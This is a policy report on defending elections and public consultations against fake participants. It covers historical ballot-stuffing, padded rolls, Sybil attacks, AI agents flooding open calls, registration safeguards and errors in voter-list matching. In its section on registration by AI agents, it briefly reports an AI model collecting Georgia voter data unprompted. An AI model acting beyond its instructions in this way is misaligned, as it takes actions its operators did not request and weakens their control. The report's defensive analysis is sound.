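# Defending electorates against nonhuman participants: lessons from ballot-stuffing and voter roll fraud

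## What counts as a fake participant, and what AI agents change

A fake participant is a vote, signature, comment or other entry in a public decision that no entitled person chose to make. The electorate is everyone entitled to take part, whether by voting, signing a petition, answering a public consultation or joining a deliberation (an organized discussion among citizens). Fakes were once routine in American city politics. Blakemore (2020), in *Voter fraud used to be rampant. Now it's an anomaly*, recounts how party organizations known as political machines registered voters under false names and sent the same men to the polls several times in a day. Such fraud is now rare. Blakemore cites a 2007 analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, which found rates between 0.0003 and 0.0025 percent in states where people had alleged fraud in the 2000 and 2004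 elections. AI agents, which are programs that fill in forms and write letters by themselves, reopen the problem, mostly where nobody checks who is taking part.

### Terms

A phantom voter is a name on the roll with no living, eligible person behind it, such as that of a man who died in March but is still on the register in November. A padded roll is one that contains phantom, duplicate or ineligible entries, through fraud or neglect. Steffens (1904) reports in *The worst-governed city in the country* that the official who drew up Philadelphia's voting list padded it with dead dogs, children and people who had never existed. Impersonation is taking part under a real person's name without their consent. A friend of Steffens was on the lists of three wards and voted in none of them, but his ward leader used to tell him how he had voted. Ballot-stuffing is adding ballots that no voter cast,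 as when an election officer slips a bundle of marked papers into the box before the polls open.

Two other terms come from outside elections. Astroturfing makes a paid or organized campaign look like spontaneous public opinion, as when a trade association pays a firm to send a regulator thousands of letters from "worried customers". In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many participants, for example by answering an online survey from forty accounts.

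An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the result and repeats. A resident might tell an agent to object to a planning application, and the agent would find the council's form, write the objection and file it, none of which is fraudulent.

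### Three tests

Every real participant passes three tests. They are eligible, meaning they are alive and the rules entitle them to take part. They are counted only once, however many names, accounts or ballots they control. And they take part knowingly and by their own choice.

| Kind of entry | Test it breaks |
|---|---|
| Vote in a phantom voter's name | Eligible |
| Padded roll | None, until someone uses an entry |
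| Impersonation | Own choice |
| Ballot-stuffing | Eligible: no voter stands behind the extra ballots |
| Sybil attack | Counted once |
| Astroturfing | Depends on whose names the campaign uses |
| Entry filed by an AI agent | Depends on who asked for it, and how often |

Astroturfing has no fixed place in the table because campaigns get their names in different ways. Some invent people, who fail the test of eligibility, while others use the names of real people who never agreed, which fails the test of choice. The comments that American regulators received in 2017 on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, included both kinds. A third kind of campaign may pass every test. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes apps that send supporters AI-written messages, each in the supporter's own style, to post under their own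 names with a couple of taps. Kunst and colleagues regard this as a new threat to public debate because readers mistake a centrally directed message for thousands of independent opinions. They may well be right that this deceives readers, but the supporters are real people, and an official who rejected their comments as fake would be silencing citizens.

### A name on the roll is not yet a vote

Voting in a phantom's name takes two steps. First, the name has to be on the roll, either because someone added it or because no one removed it after the voter died or moved away, which can happen through neglect alone. Then a person who intends to cheat has to cast a ballot under that name.

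False names on a voter roll don't prove that fraudulent votes were cast, nor do fraudulent votes prove that the roll was padded. Philadelphia supplies some evidence of each. Shortly before an election, the reformer Rudolph Blankenburg sent a registered letter to every voter on the roll of one selected division. Steffens reports that 63 percent came back with markings such as "removed" or "deceased", including 61 of the 62 letters sent to one house. Because Blankenburg had chosen the division, the figure can't be applied to the whole city, and it doesn't show how many ballots were cast under those names. Steffens also quotes a Municipal League report that officials in one division returned 252 votes where fewer than a hundred legal voters lived, so someone had either used false names or stuffed the box.

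*Tammany's Control of New York By Professional Criminals* (Turner, 1909) describes the repeaters, men whom New York's Democratic organization, Tammany Hall, sent out to vote again and again under false names. In the morning they usually voted under fictitious registrations and the names of residents who had died, moved or gone to jail. In the afternoon they voted under the registered names that nobody had used yet. The padded roll gave them names to vote under. A politician who finds ten thousand dead people on a register today has likewise found ten thousand opportunities for fraud, but to prove fraud, an investigator still has to show that somebody voted under one of those names.

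### Closed lists and open calls

Most elections use a closed list, meaning that only people on a list drawn up beforehand may take part. Most public consultations are open calls, which anyone may join. With a closed list, officials can inspect the names before voting starts, and they know the maximum number of legitimate votes. In an open call, the two steps of phantom voting become one, because typing a name into the form both creates the participant and uses it. Officials also have no maximum to compare the number of replies with, so they can't tell from the count whether 40,000 replies came from 40,000 authors or one.

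*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studies peer-to-peer networks, in which computers cooperate without a central operator. Such networks often spread the same task over several machines so that one faulty machine does little harm, but this protection fails if one machine can pass for many. The paper shows formally that without a central authority to vouch for identities, this attack is always possible, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that it calls unrealistic. An electoral register, despite its errors, is such an authority. The organisers of an open call have to use one, for instance by matching names against the register afterwards, or find a substitute such as a personhood credential, a digital token that proves its holder is one real person without revealing who. Otherwise they should not treat the number of replies as a measure of anything.

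### What a counted fake costs

A simple model helps to compare old fraud with new:

cost of a counted fake = cost of the identity + cost of using it + (chance of being caught × penalty)

The figures below are illustrative. They show how the arithmetic works and measure nothing.

| Per fake entry | Paid repeater, New York, 1900 | Software filing 100,000 comments in an open call |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | $0.50 | $0.01 |
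| Use | $2.00 | $0.01 |
| Chance × penalty | 0.0003 × $600 = $0.18 | 5% × $50,000, spread over 100,000 entries = $0.025 |
| Total | $2.68 | $0.045 |

Two of the numbers for 1900 have a rough basis in historical sources. Summers (2009), in *To Make the Wheels Revolve We Must Have Grease*, quotes an observer who in 1868 put the votes of Philadelphia day laborers at one to five dollars apiece, which makes two dollars a plausible wage for a false vote. The chance of being caught, 0.0003, comes from Turner, who counted an average of fifteen convictions a year in election cases and believed that Tammany could get 50,000 illegal votes. Turner was a muckraker whose article is full of ethnic prejudice, and the 50,000 is a guess. If the true number was 5,000, the risk per vote was ten times higher and the total comes to $4.30.

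Even at the lower price, 100,000 false votes would have cost $268,000 in 1900. The software makes the same number of entries for $4,500, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap.

Each repeater ran a separate risk at each polling place, so total risk rose with every vote. The operator of the software faces one prosecution for the whole batch, so the risk per entry falls as the batch grows. If investigators became ten times better and caught half of all such operators, the cost per fake would rise from 4.5 cents to 27 cents, still a tenth of the price in 1900. An identity check that cost the attacker five dollars per name would raise the cost of the batch to about half a million dollars. Filtering also helps, because the model measures cost per counted fake. If officials detect and discard nine entries in ten, each one that gets through costs ten times as much. Penalties still matter,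 but imposing a cost on every identity does more against cheap bulk entries.

### What held the old fraud in check

Where a political machine controlled the police and the election officers, the law did little to stop voting fraud, and logistics limited it more. A hostile Pennsylvania newspaper, in *Vast Hordes of Repeaters are voted in Philadelphia without Semblance of Restraint* (1902), alleged thousands of fraudulent ballots but reported only one arrest.

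False votes required people to cast them. Turner estimated that one man could cast five to ten votes at a general election, and that the two largest gangs in New York could muster at most 2,500 men and 20,000 votes between them. An honest clerk might also recognize a man who came back. In Philadelphia the men changed coats and hats between rounds, and Object of History's *Arrest of a Repeater* describes men who grew beards before an election and shaved them off in stages. When organizers ran short of local men, they had to bring in others from elsewhere. New York drew gangs from New Jersey and Philadelphia, and New York gangs also traveled to Philadelphia. ExplorePAHistory's *New York roughs driving Buckalew voters from the polls* reproduces a magazine cover from October 1872 that shows New York repeaters, purportedly in Republican pay, arriving at a Philadelphia railroad depot.

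All of this took accomplices, who could talk. Turner's repeaters moved in squads of ten or twelve under a lieutenant, who identified himself to the party's man at each polling place with a special button or hand signal. Including the officials who looked away, hundreds of people would have known about a few thousand false votes. Campbell (2003), in *Machine Politics, Police Corruption, and the Persistence of Vote Fraud*, argues that this pushed fraud toward city contests, because stealing a race for governor or Congress took more votes and was more likely to be discovered. Historians disagree about how much fraud there was despite this risk. Campbell thinks that scholars have neglected it, and draws on thousands of pages of sworn testimony about the Louisville election of 1905. Others Campbell cites, including Alexander Keyssar, hold that most elections of the period were honest and that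 the famous stories are exaggerated.

In an open call on the internet, software removes the need for bodies and travel, and nearly all the need for accomplices. Douceur opens with a line from the media scholar Judith Donath, that some claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Simple scripts had loosened the limits of time and energy well before AI agents arrived, but they left traces. As Kunst and colleagues explain, astroturfing campaigns used to become easier to detect as they grew, because large volumes required templates and identical messages are easy to spot. An AI model can word every message differently at almost no extra cost. Reid and colleagues point out that threats such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents, so a penalty can deter misuse only if investigators can trace the person responsible.

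AI agents change much less where voters must appear in person. An agent may fill in a registration form, but someone still has to walk into the polling place and give the name, and that person must be paid, can be recognized and could later testify about the fraud.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, suggests what can happen when registration is free. Researchers at the security company Wiz found its database exposed. Their report, *Hacking Moltbook*, counts 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register and had no way to tell an agent from a person using a script. Moltbook had no rule against running many agents, but a public consultation that counted each of these registrations as a citizen would have overstated the number of people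 taking part by a factor of 88.

The average doesn't show how unevenly agents are spread across owners. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz says he could register a million agents in minutes. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he had his own agent do so. If those accounts are part of the 1.5 million, Nagli made two thirds of the total, and the other owners averaged about 29 each. The count of owners is also rough, because linking an agent to a human operator is optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

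Most of the names were inactive, like those on a padded voter roll. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 active agents, roughly one for every eight in that early total. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports a similar figure of 175,036.

People also seem to have been behind much of the activity. Agents on the site normally wake on a fixed schedule, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured how regular the gaps between each account's posts were. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent posted as regularly as an agent running by itself, while 54.8 percent were erratic enough to suggest a person was prompting them. Timing is imperfect evidence, since a programmer can add random delays. Li also found that a few identities were enough to produce much of the volume. Four accounts, posting within fractions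 of a second of one another, wrote 32 percent of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5 percent after the site's operators intervened.

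## Building a voter roll that is hard to pad

A closed list is only as secure as the procedure for adding names to it. The people designing that procedure have to decide who starts an entry, what evidence the applicant gives, who checks the evidence, when the list closes and who may read it. Most choices that make padding harder also make registration harder for some eligible voters, so officials have to weigh both effects.

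### Who starts an entry

Gregory Downs writes in an essay for Talking Points Memo that in the early 1800s almost nobody outside Massachusetts registered to vote, and that when someone challenged a man's age or residence, there was often no way to prove either. Pennsylvania, Connecticut and New York passed registration laws between 1836 and 1840, though Pennsylvania's covered only Philadelphia and New York's covered only New York City.

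If the state draws up the voter list itself, nobody is left off for failing to apply, but the official who compiles the list can pad it. In the Philadelphia that Steffens described, that official added the names of dead dogs. American reformers favored personal registration, in which voters appear before a registrar ahead of the election and sign. A repeater must then appear twice for each false vote, and the officer at the polls can compare signatures. Personal registration does little when the registrar takes part in the fraud. Joseph Harris's *Registration of voters in the United States* (1929) is a 390-page study of the subject. His second volume for the Brookings Institution (1934) covers registration fraud alongside repeating and ballot-box stuffing, and discusses the responsibility of election officers for such frauds.

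Another method is to let one person register a whole household. This is cheap and adds people who would never apply themselves, but it also lets one person enter names that nobody else has vouched for. Northern Ireland registered voters this way until the UK Parliament's *Electoral Fraud (Northern Ireland) Act 2002* required each voter's signature, date of birth and national insurance number, which the state uses for tax and benefits. Everyone also had to apply again each year, according to *Opinion on the Electoral Law*, a review of the United Kingdom's rules.

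The Electoral Commission (2003), in *The Electoral Fraud (Northern Ireland) Act 2002*, compared the last household register, from August 2002, with the first individual register, from that December. The new register had about 120,000 fewer names, a drop of 10 percent. Coverage of the adult population fell from 95.5 percent to about 86 percent.

Nobody knows how many of the missing 120,000 were phantoms. The Commission thought the old figure was too high, but it could not measure the effect on fraud because no one had measured fraud beforehand and there had been few if any successful prosecutions. It attributed most of the non-registration to the end of carry-forward, under which officials kept a name for a year when no form came back. This kept the names of people who had died or moved away, but also of people who still lived at the address and had ignored the form. Registration fell most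 in Belfast and in deprived wards, and students, young people and people with disabilities had particular trouble with the new system. This suggests the change removed many real voters, although poor urban wards may also have had more out-of-date entries. A minister told the UK Parliament in December 2003 that the act had "proved to be successful in combating electoral fraud", a stronger claim than the Commission's evidence supported.

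*Opinion on the Electoral Law* reports that in 2005 Parliament restored the names of previously registered people who had not reapplied. The yearly canvass ended in 2006. Evidence in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Official Report (Hansard)* describes the continuous system that replaced it and cites 2008 research that found the register quite accurate. Requiring each person to apply with a number that officials can check is probably the main safeguard against invented names, while making everyone reapply each year mainly causes people to drop off the register.

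Paid canvassers reach people who would never visit an election office, but they may also have a reason to hand in as many forms as possible. In Indiana, prosecutors charged 12 employees of one registration drive with submitting falsified applications after county officials noticed irregularities in a set of paper forms (CyberScoop, *Election officials criticize Harvard study of voter registration vulnerabilities*). The North Carolina State Board of Elections (2026) is investigating complaints from seven counties that registration drive workers posed as election officials and told registered voters they had to register again. An office that records which canvasser brought in each form can recheck the whole batch when one form turns out to be false.

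### What evidence the applicant gives

The lightest requirement is a statement signed under penalty of perjury, which applicants with no documents to show can still meet. The reporter Jen Fifield notes that American states typically ask applicants to swear that they are citizens without asking for proof.

A woman in Costa Mesa, California, got her dog onto the roll this way. She cast mail ballots in the dog's name in two elections, according to the Orange County District Attorney's Office in *Costa Mesa Woman Charged with Five Felonies for Illegally Registering Her Dog* (2025). Officials counted the ballot in the 2021 vote on recalling the governor because California required no proof of identity or residence in state elections. They rejected the one in the 2022 primary because first-time voters in a federal election have to supply proof. The Orange County Registrar of Voters gives a similar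 reason in *Vote Early. It's Easy and Secure* (2025), but places the rejected ballot in the 2022 general election.

The authorities learned of the case in October 2024, when the woman who had registered her dog to vote reported herself. The dog had died by then but was still being sent ballots. LAist's *OC woman who registered her dog to vote pleads guilty to misdemeanor* calls her actions a political stunt. The case was dismissed in October 2026 under a plea agreement. She had to pay $1,500 for billboards warning against voter fraud, according to KPRC AM 950's *Woman Who Registered Dog To Vote Must Fund Billboards* (2026). The billboards showed the dog's picture, according to Torres (2026) in *Case dismissed against OC woman who registered her dog to vote*.

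One stunt can't establish how many phantom voters California has, but the two ballots make a useful comparison. The threat of six years in prison had not stopped the woman from registering the dog. She voted in the dog's name both times by the same method, and succeeded only when nobody asked for proof.

Many registration systems ask for personal facts that officials can match against a record, such as a date of birth or a license number. This is convenient for voters and cheap for the state. *Voter Identity Theft* (2017), by Sweeney, Yoo and Zang, reports that Arizona put the cost of processing a registration at 83 cents on paper and 3 cents online. But such facts prove identity only if nobody else knows them. The paper found that in 2016 the websites of 35 states and the District of Columbia let anyone who entered the right facts request a change to an existing registration. It estimated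 that software could submit false changes for 1 percent of the voters on all 36 sites for a total of $10,081 to $24,926.

The study deals with changes to existing entries, which can hurt real voters even if no fake ones are added. If a voter's address on the roll is changed without their knowledge, they may turn up at a polling place that doesn't have their name. Before the June 2016 primary in Riverside County, California, an impostor reportedly changed the party registration of possibly hundreds of voters. Most of them received provisional ballots, which did not count because the roll no longer listed these voters as Republicans.

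### Who checks it

Election officials objected that Sweeney and colleagues had estimated the cost of only the first step, submitting a change. They told CyberScoop that workers in Colorado and Indiana review every new or amended registration, and that both states mail a notice to the new address after an address change. In Indiana, the change fails if the notice comes back undeliverable. Colorado's website had recently cut off a state election official within minutes because she was looking up records too quickly. Yoo replied that an attacker could disguise where the requests came from. The study shows how cheaply someone could submit false changes, but not how many would get through.

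If an impostor changed a voter's address, a notice sent only to the new address may warn nobody. Mailing a second copy to the old address costs little and reaches the person most likely to object.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has argued that the hacking threat exists only because states introduced online registration. Judd Choate, Colorado's elections director, told CyberScoop that an impostor needs the same data to change a registration by mail. He is right, but paper forms also slow fraud down and leave handwriting as evidence. Online forms can leave traces too, if the state keeps them. When a Colorado voter complained that someone had changed her party, officials traced the change to an IP address, and the culprit appeared to be her ex-husband. The Riverside investigators had more trouble because California had reportedly not kept adequate logs. Such records also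 let the government investigate individual voters. Axios' *FBI gets voter's IP address in new fraud probe tactic* (2026) reports that an FBI agent asked South Carolina officials for the IP address behind one voter's online registration, in an inquiry that critics call a federal intrusion.

All this assumes that officials have something to check an application against, and in Ghana in 2008 they had almost nothing. The country had no national identity card system, so applicants stated their name, address and parents' names, and an official wrote them down. The Electoral Commission expected 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million, which left more names on the provisional roll than the country's estimated number of adults. Some of the extra registrants had lost their voter cards and registered again by mistake, but the two main parties also accused each other of transporting supporters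 to register illegally.

In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln (2012) tested whether observers could help prevent irregularities in voter registration. Working with a coalition of Ghanaian civil society groups, they randomly picked 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 similar ones to go without. Within those 13 constituencies, they sent observers to a random quarter of the electoral areas, the small units in which people register. The observers came unannounced, stayed for an hour or two on the first visit and up to a day on later ones, and filled in a checklist, but were not allowed to intervene.

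The researchers drew lots twice because party agents had vans and could phone one another. If an observer at one center merely sends the agents to the next, the second center's numbers include displaced fraud, so it is no longer a fair comparison. Constituencies with no observers provide a cleaner baseline.

Across the 868 areas, the roll grew by an average of 25.7 percent between 2004 and 2008. In constituencies with observers, it grew about 3.5 percentage points less in the areas they visited than in the others. But an area's roll grew about 2.7 points more for each observed area within five kilometers. Ichino and Schündeln conclude that agents took some of their supporters to nearby centers, because those centers should have registered fewer people if observers had only made officials slower and more careful.

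Some of the fraud seems to have stopped altogether. Voter rolls in unobserved areas with no observed neighbor grew about 4.1 points less than rolls in constituencies without observers, perhaps because word of the observers spread. By these estimates, even the roll in an unobserved area with one observed neighbor grew about 1.4 points less than it would have without observers in the constituency. The 4.1-point estimate has weaker statistical support than the other two figures. An analysis that ignored neighbors found an effect half as large, and could not distinguish it from chance. An election office with few observers would benefit from keeping their schedule secret and sending them to clusters of neighboring centers.

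### When the list closes and who may read it

Closing the list some weeks before the vote gives people time to find false names on it. Federal law lets American states close registration up to 30 days ahead, as Sweeney and colleagues note, while Idaho, Minnesota and New Hampshire allowed it on election day. Late registration helps people who move house or notice the election late, and it gives voters a chance to correct entries that someone has tampered with. But nobody outside the election office can inspect a name added on election day before its holder votes.

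In October 2021, Mahabubul Tayub, a candidate for mayor of Millbourne, a Pennsylvania borough of about 1,200 people, found that the voter roll included people he knew who lived elsewhere. *A failed plot to steal a local Pa. election* (Walker, 2025) reports that Tayub's opponent and two associates had used the state's website to register nearly three dozen outsiders in the borough, many of whom had agreed to it, and had then cast mail ballots in their names. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) estimated that the scheme added about 5 percent to the roll. The opponent still lost, by about 165 votes to 138, according to *Millbourne Borough Official and Former Official Sentenced to Prison for Election Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2025).

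Open inspection worked in Millbourne because the roll had fewer than 600 names and a rival had a strong reason to read them. Even so, Tayub's lawyer filed the complaint only five days before the election. In Orange County, with 1.9 million registered voters, three dozen false names would add 0.002 percent to the roll, and no candidate would recognize the people. Larger places need to search by computer for patterns such as many new voters at one address or many applications from one email account. The Millbourne plotter, for example, repeatedly used four of his own email addresses.

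Ghana also lets voters inspect the provisional roll and object to names. In 2008 people challenged about 0.4 percent of new registrations, or roughly 8,000 names. That was ten times the 2004 rate, but the commission had registered 1.2 million more people than it expected. Public inspection is worth having, but it can't make up for weak checks when people register.

It is harder to decide how much of the roll should be public. In a lawsuit against the Orange County registrar, the US Justice Department seeks documents that include driver's license numbers, Social Security numbers and images of signatures. The registrar had blacked these out in the records of 17 former registrants. The dispute is about federal law, but publishing these details would also carry a practical risk, because websites use some of them to verify a voter's identity. Neighbors and rival candidates can spot a phantom voter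 from a name and address, so publishing the numbers as well would help impostors more than it would help people checking the roll.

### Registration as a barrier

The most serious criticism of strict registration is that governments have used it to exclude citizens they did not want to vote. Alabama's 1901 constitution required citizens to register again, and Downs argues that perhaps no other measure in the constitution excluded so many people so ruthlessly. Fewer than 3,000 Black citizens got onto the new rolls. Some 40,000 white men also failed to register, and turnout fell from 162,302 to 91,863. South Carolina had made all its voters register again in 1882, and the Republican vote there, which came largely from Black citizens, dropped from 58,071 in 1880 to 13,740 in 1888. States outside the South also used registration this way. California purged San Francisco's rolls in 1878 until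 they held only 54 percent of the city's adult men, and Massachusetts designed its registration and literacy rules to keep immigrants from voting.

Defenders of such laws can argue that a fall in turnout may mean less fraud, and *Vote buying in nineteenth century US elections* reviews that argument. The political scientist Philip Converse thought that perhaps 40 percent of the votes in dense, transient city districts had been fraudulent before the reforms. Others, including Howard and Kay Allen, doubted this because most of the writing that alleged fraud was partisan and undocumented. The dispute resembles the one over Northern Ireland's missing names because in both cases nobody had counted the phantom voters before the rules changed. In Alabama, at least the motive is clear, because the framers of the new constitution said they meant to establish white supremacy. Any office that tightens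 its rules should first check a random sample of entries to find out how many belong to real, eligible people, because otherwise it can't tell afterwards whom it has removed.

Reformers now propose that the state once again create each voter's entry, this time from records it already holds. In Colorado and Oregon, people who show the motor vehicle office documents that satisfy the requirements for voting are registered automatically, as Alexander Keyssar explains in the Institute for Responsive Government's *Making Participation Possible*. Keyssar argues that this makes registration seamless for voters and keeps the lists reliable. The case for reliability is good, because an invented voter would need documents that satisfy a clerk. But people who don't drive may never visit the office, so they must still be able to apply in the ordinary way. A clerk's mistake can also register an ineligible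 person who never asked to be registered. And the old Philadelphia problem returns if one office controls both the source records and the roll. An outside auditor who compared a sample of the two would make it much harder to add invented names.

### Registration by AI agents

No case of an AI agent registering a voter appears to have been documented in 2025 or 2026. In the nearest reported incident, Wickert and Groves (2026), in *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*, report that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, collected Georgia voter data unprompted. Anthropic and the state both say that the data was public and that Claude did not enter the registration system. Anthropic adds that Claude took only aggregate counts. The Brennan Center (2026) finds no evidence that anyone corrupted a state's registration database in any earlier election.

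The absence of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a form that an agent filled in correctly may look just like one that a citizen typed. In the Riverside episode, officials failed to trace even a clumsy intruder.

AI agents weaken defenses that rely on fraud being laborious. Questions about personal facts offer little protection against software that can look up the answers and enter them thousands of times. Clerks who review every form are a safeguard at normal volumes, but a flood of plausible applications just before the deadline could overwhelm them and delay honest people who applied late. Limits on how quickly applications can be submitted help, provided they don't rely on internet addresses alone. An election office can also close online registration a week or two before in-person registration.

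Checks that involve a physical place work much better. For example, a new registration could take effect only after the applicant returns a code mailed to the stated address. An agent can fill in the form, but a person has to collect the mail. Anyone registering a thousand fake voters would then need either a thousand mailboxes or a few shared by many registrants. Those shared addresses stand out when officials sort the roll by address, as the house with 62 registered letters did in Philadelphia. Dormitories and shelters will stand out too, so officials should visit crowded addresses and never automatically reject the registrations there. People without reliable mail need the option of confirming in person.

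A mailed code would not have stopped the Millbourne plotters, who chose addresses where they could collect the mail. It would have limited them to the number of mailboxes they could reach, which was roughly their limit anyway. The same rule has to cover paper forms, online forms and canvassers' batches. In Ghana the agents needed only a van to get to an unwatched center, and an operator with software can switch to the least guarded way of registering even more easily.

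## Removing phantom entries without removing real voters

Election officials have to remove duplicate entries and people who have died or moved from the voter roll, a process called list maintenance. About one American in ten moves each year, as Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) note in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, and movers don't have to tell local election officials. Removing too few names leaves entries that impostors could use, but removing too many stops citizens from voting. Morse, Orey and Bautista (2025), in *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance*, describe a dispute in which some groups call removal "purging" and others call the lists "dirty".

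### From record to removal

Officials begin by collecting records of events that end a registration. They regularly check death records, which in many states come from the vital statistics agency, according to WESA's *How do states ensure dead people's ballots aren't counted?* (2022). Evidence of moves comes from the postal service, driver's license offices and other states where the person has since registered. Citizenship records are a newer and more disputed source.

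Election offices match death and change-of-address records to the voter roll. Washington State compares death records with the roll on name, date of birth and the last four digits of the Social Security number. Postal records are weaker evidence because a change-of-address request does not include a date of birth. At the time of Huber and colleagues' study, 30 states and the District of Columbia pooled their data through the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a nonprofit that sends each member a list of registrants who may have died, moved or registered twice.

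If records suggest that a voter has moved, the office usually mails a card to the registered address asking the voter to confirm it. If the voter doesn't reply, federal law requires most states to wait before removing the registration, and they mark it inactive in the meantime. An inactive voter can still vote, but may face a stricter identity check and may stop getting official mail about elections.

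Some mistakes will remain despite these safeguards, so the procedure needs a way to correct them. Wisconsin lets people register on election day, so a wrongly removed voter can take the time to register again and still vote. A state that closes registration a month before the election doesn't offer this remedy and should be slower to remove anyone.

### Dead names and dead voters

*Inaccurate, Costly, and Inefficient* (Pew Center on the States, 2012) found more than 1.8 million dead people on American voter rolls, roughly 1 percent of all registrations, and 2.75 million people registered in more than one state. The research compared voter lists with Social Security death records, postal address changes and commercial data.

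Wu, Yorgason and colleagues (2024), in *Are Dead People Voting by Mail*, looked for votes cast in dead people's names. They chose Washington because it mails a ballot to every registered voter, which critics say invites fraud. From about 4.5 million people who voted between 2011 and 2018, they picked out those who shared a full name, age, county and gender with someone who had died more than 90 days before the election. They left out later deaths because voters can mail their ballots up to 90 days ahead, and those votes still count if the voter then dies.

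The search produced 907 candidate matches. The public death records lacked exact birth dates, so the researchers looked for them in obituaries and on genealogy websites. They found that 697 of the candidates paired records of two different people and that the birth dates matched in 11. They couldn't find a date for the remaining 199. If those matched at the same rate of 1.6 percent, they would add three, for an estimate of 14 suspicious votes. Even if all 199 were true matches, the total would be 210, or fewer than one voter in 20,000. A separate check of deaths within the 90 days found about 54 ballots that arrived more than a week after the voter died, some of which may have been delayed in the mail.

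Washington continually removes dead people from its roll, using better data than the researchers had, so the study measures only the fraud that occurs despite those removals. Its low numbers are therefore no reason to leave the dead on the roll. The study also can't detect a relative who fills in a dying person's ballot. Relatives seem to be the most common culprits. Of 24 cases in a Heritage Foundation database in which someone used a dead person's absentee ballot, 21 involved a family member.

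Advocates of stricter roll maintenance cite larger figures. The Heritage Foundation's *How Long Has Election Fraud Been a Problem?* (2026) repeats a count of almost 15,000 votes in dead people's names across 42 states in 2016 and 2018. The count comes from the Public Interest Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for cleaner rolls, and Heritage doesn't explain how the group ruled out namesakes. In Washington, ruling out namesakes eliminated more than three quarters of the possible matches outright and confirmed about one in eighty, so readers can't judge a total without knowing how strictly the records were matched.

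### Why innocent records match

A false match occurs when someone mistakes the records of two different people for those of one person. Suppose 300 people on a roll are called Maria Garcia, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or 21,900 days. They form 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 possible pairs. Each pair has a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing a birth date, so about two pairs will share one by chance. An official who treats a matching name and birth date as proof of identity will wrongly label about two pairs as duplicates.

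The problem grows quickly when states combine their rolls, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of people.

| People with the same name | Possible pairs | Accidental matches on birth date | If the last four Social Security digits must also match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 44,850 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 600 | 179,700 | 8 | 0.0008 |
| 3,000 | 4,498,500 | 205 | 0.02 |

McDonald and Levitt (2008) applied this reasoning to New Jersey's 2004 election. They found 884 pairs of votes with the same first name, last name and birth date, and simulated how many such pairs chance alone would produce. The excess suggested that between 300 and 500 people had voted twice. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, extended the method to the whole country and found that it greatly overestimated double voting. It did not account for names going in and out of fashion,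 which makes people with the same name more likely to be born in the same few years. Birthdays also cluster within the year, since women named June, for example, tend to be born in June.

Goel and colleagues therefore worked separately on each combination of first name, last name and birth year, using the formula:

double votes = (m − N × s) / (1 − s)

Here m is the number of pairs of votes that share a birthday, N is the number of possible pairs, and s is the chance that two such people share a birthday. If 100 voters have the same name and birth year, they form 4,950 pairs, and about 13.6 of these would match by chance if birthdays were evenly spread. If the records show 15 matches, the estimate is 1.4 double votes.

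In a sample of 104 million votes from the 2012 presidential election, 763,133 pairs shared a name and birth date. Researchers estimated that 97 percent of these pairs were two different people. Scaled up to the whole electorate, the rest came to about 33,000 double votes, or one in 4,000.

Even that estimate of double votes is probably too high, because clerks sometimes record a vote against the wrong name. A television station once reported that Charles Jeter Jr., a North Carolina legislator, had voted in two states in 2004. His mother had actually signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration, which nobody had removed. When Goel and colleagues checked Philadelphia's poll books against its electronic records, they found that the electronic records wrongly showed 1 percent of nonvoters as having voted. If that error rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about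 10,000, and a rate of 1.3 percent would explain nearly all the apparent double votes.

### Crosscheck

The Interstate Crosscheck Program, now defunct, sent each member state a list of its registrants who shared a first name, last name and birth date with a registrant in another member state. In 2012 it flagged more than a million records. Goel and colleagues obtained the list for Iowa, which contained 100,140 pairs. In 65 percent of the pairs, at least one state lacked the Social Security digits that would have shown whether both records belonged to the same person. Where both states had the digits, about three quarters of the pairs were the same person registered twice.

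Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older registration when those digits matched and the middle names were consistent. Indiana wrote a looser version into law that required only the same name and birth date. The voting records of the 25,987 confirmed duplicates show what canceling the older entry would have done:

| Registration used to vote in 2012 | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 7 |
| Only the older one | 2,542 |
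| Only the newer one, or date unknown | 9,430 |
| Neither | 14,008 |

Canceling the older entries would have stopped at most seven double votes and obstructed 2,542 apparently legitimate ones, or more than 300 for each double vote prevented. Even if double voting were ten times as common, the ratio would be 36 to 1. The older entry is often the current one because people move back to a state where they once registered. The dates also aren't comparable across states, because some record the first registration and others the last change. A federal appeals court blocked Indiana's policy in 2019. More than half of the confirmed duplicates produced no vote in either state, which suggests that asking voters by letter which entry to keep would usually do no harm.

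### Wisconsin's suspected movers

Letters also have a weakness, because people who don't reply may still live at the address. In October 2017 ERIC gave Wisconsin the names of 341,855 registrants who might have moved. The state sent each a postcard, and 6,153 confirmed that they still lived at the address. It removed the other 335,702 immediately, because the federal law that imposes a waiting period doesn't apply to Wisconsin.

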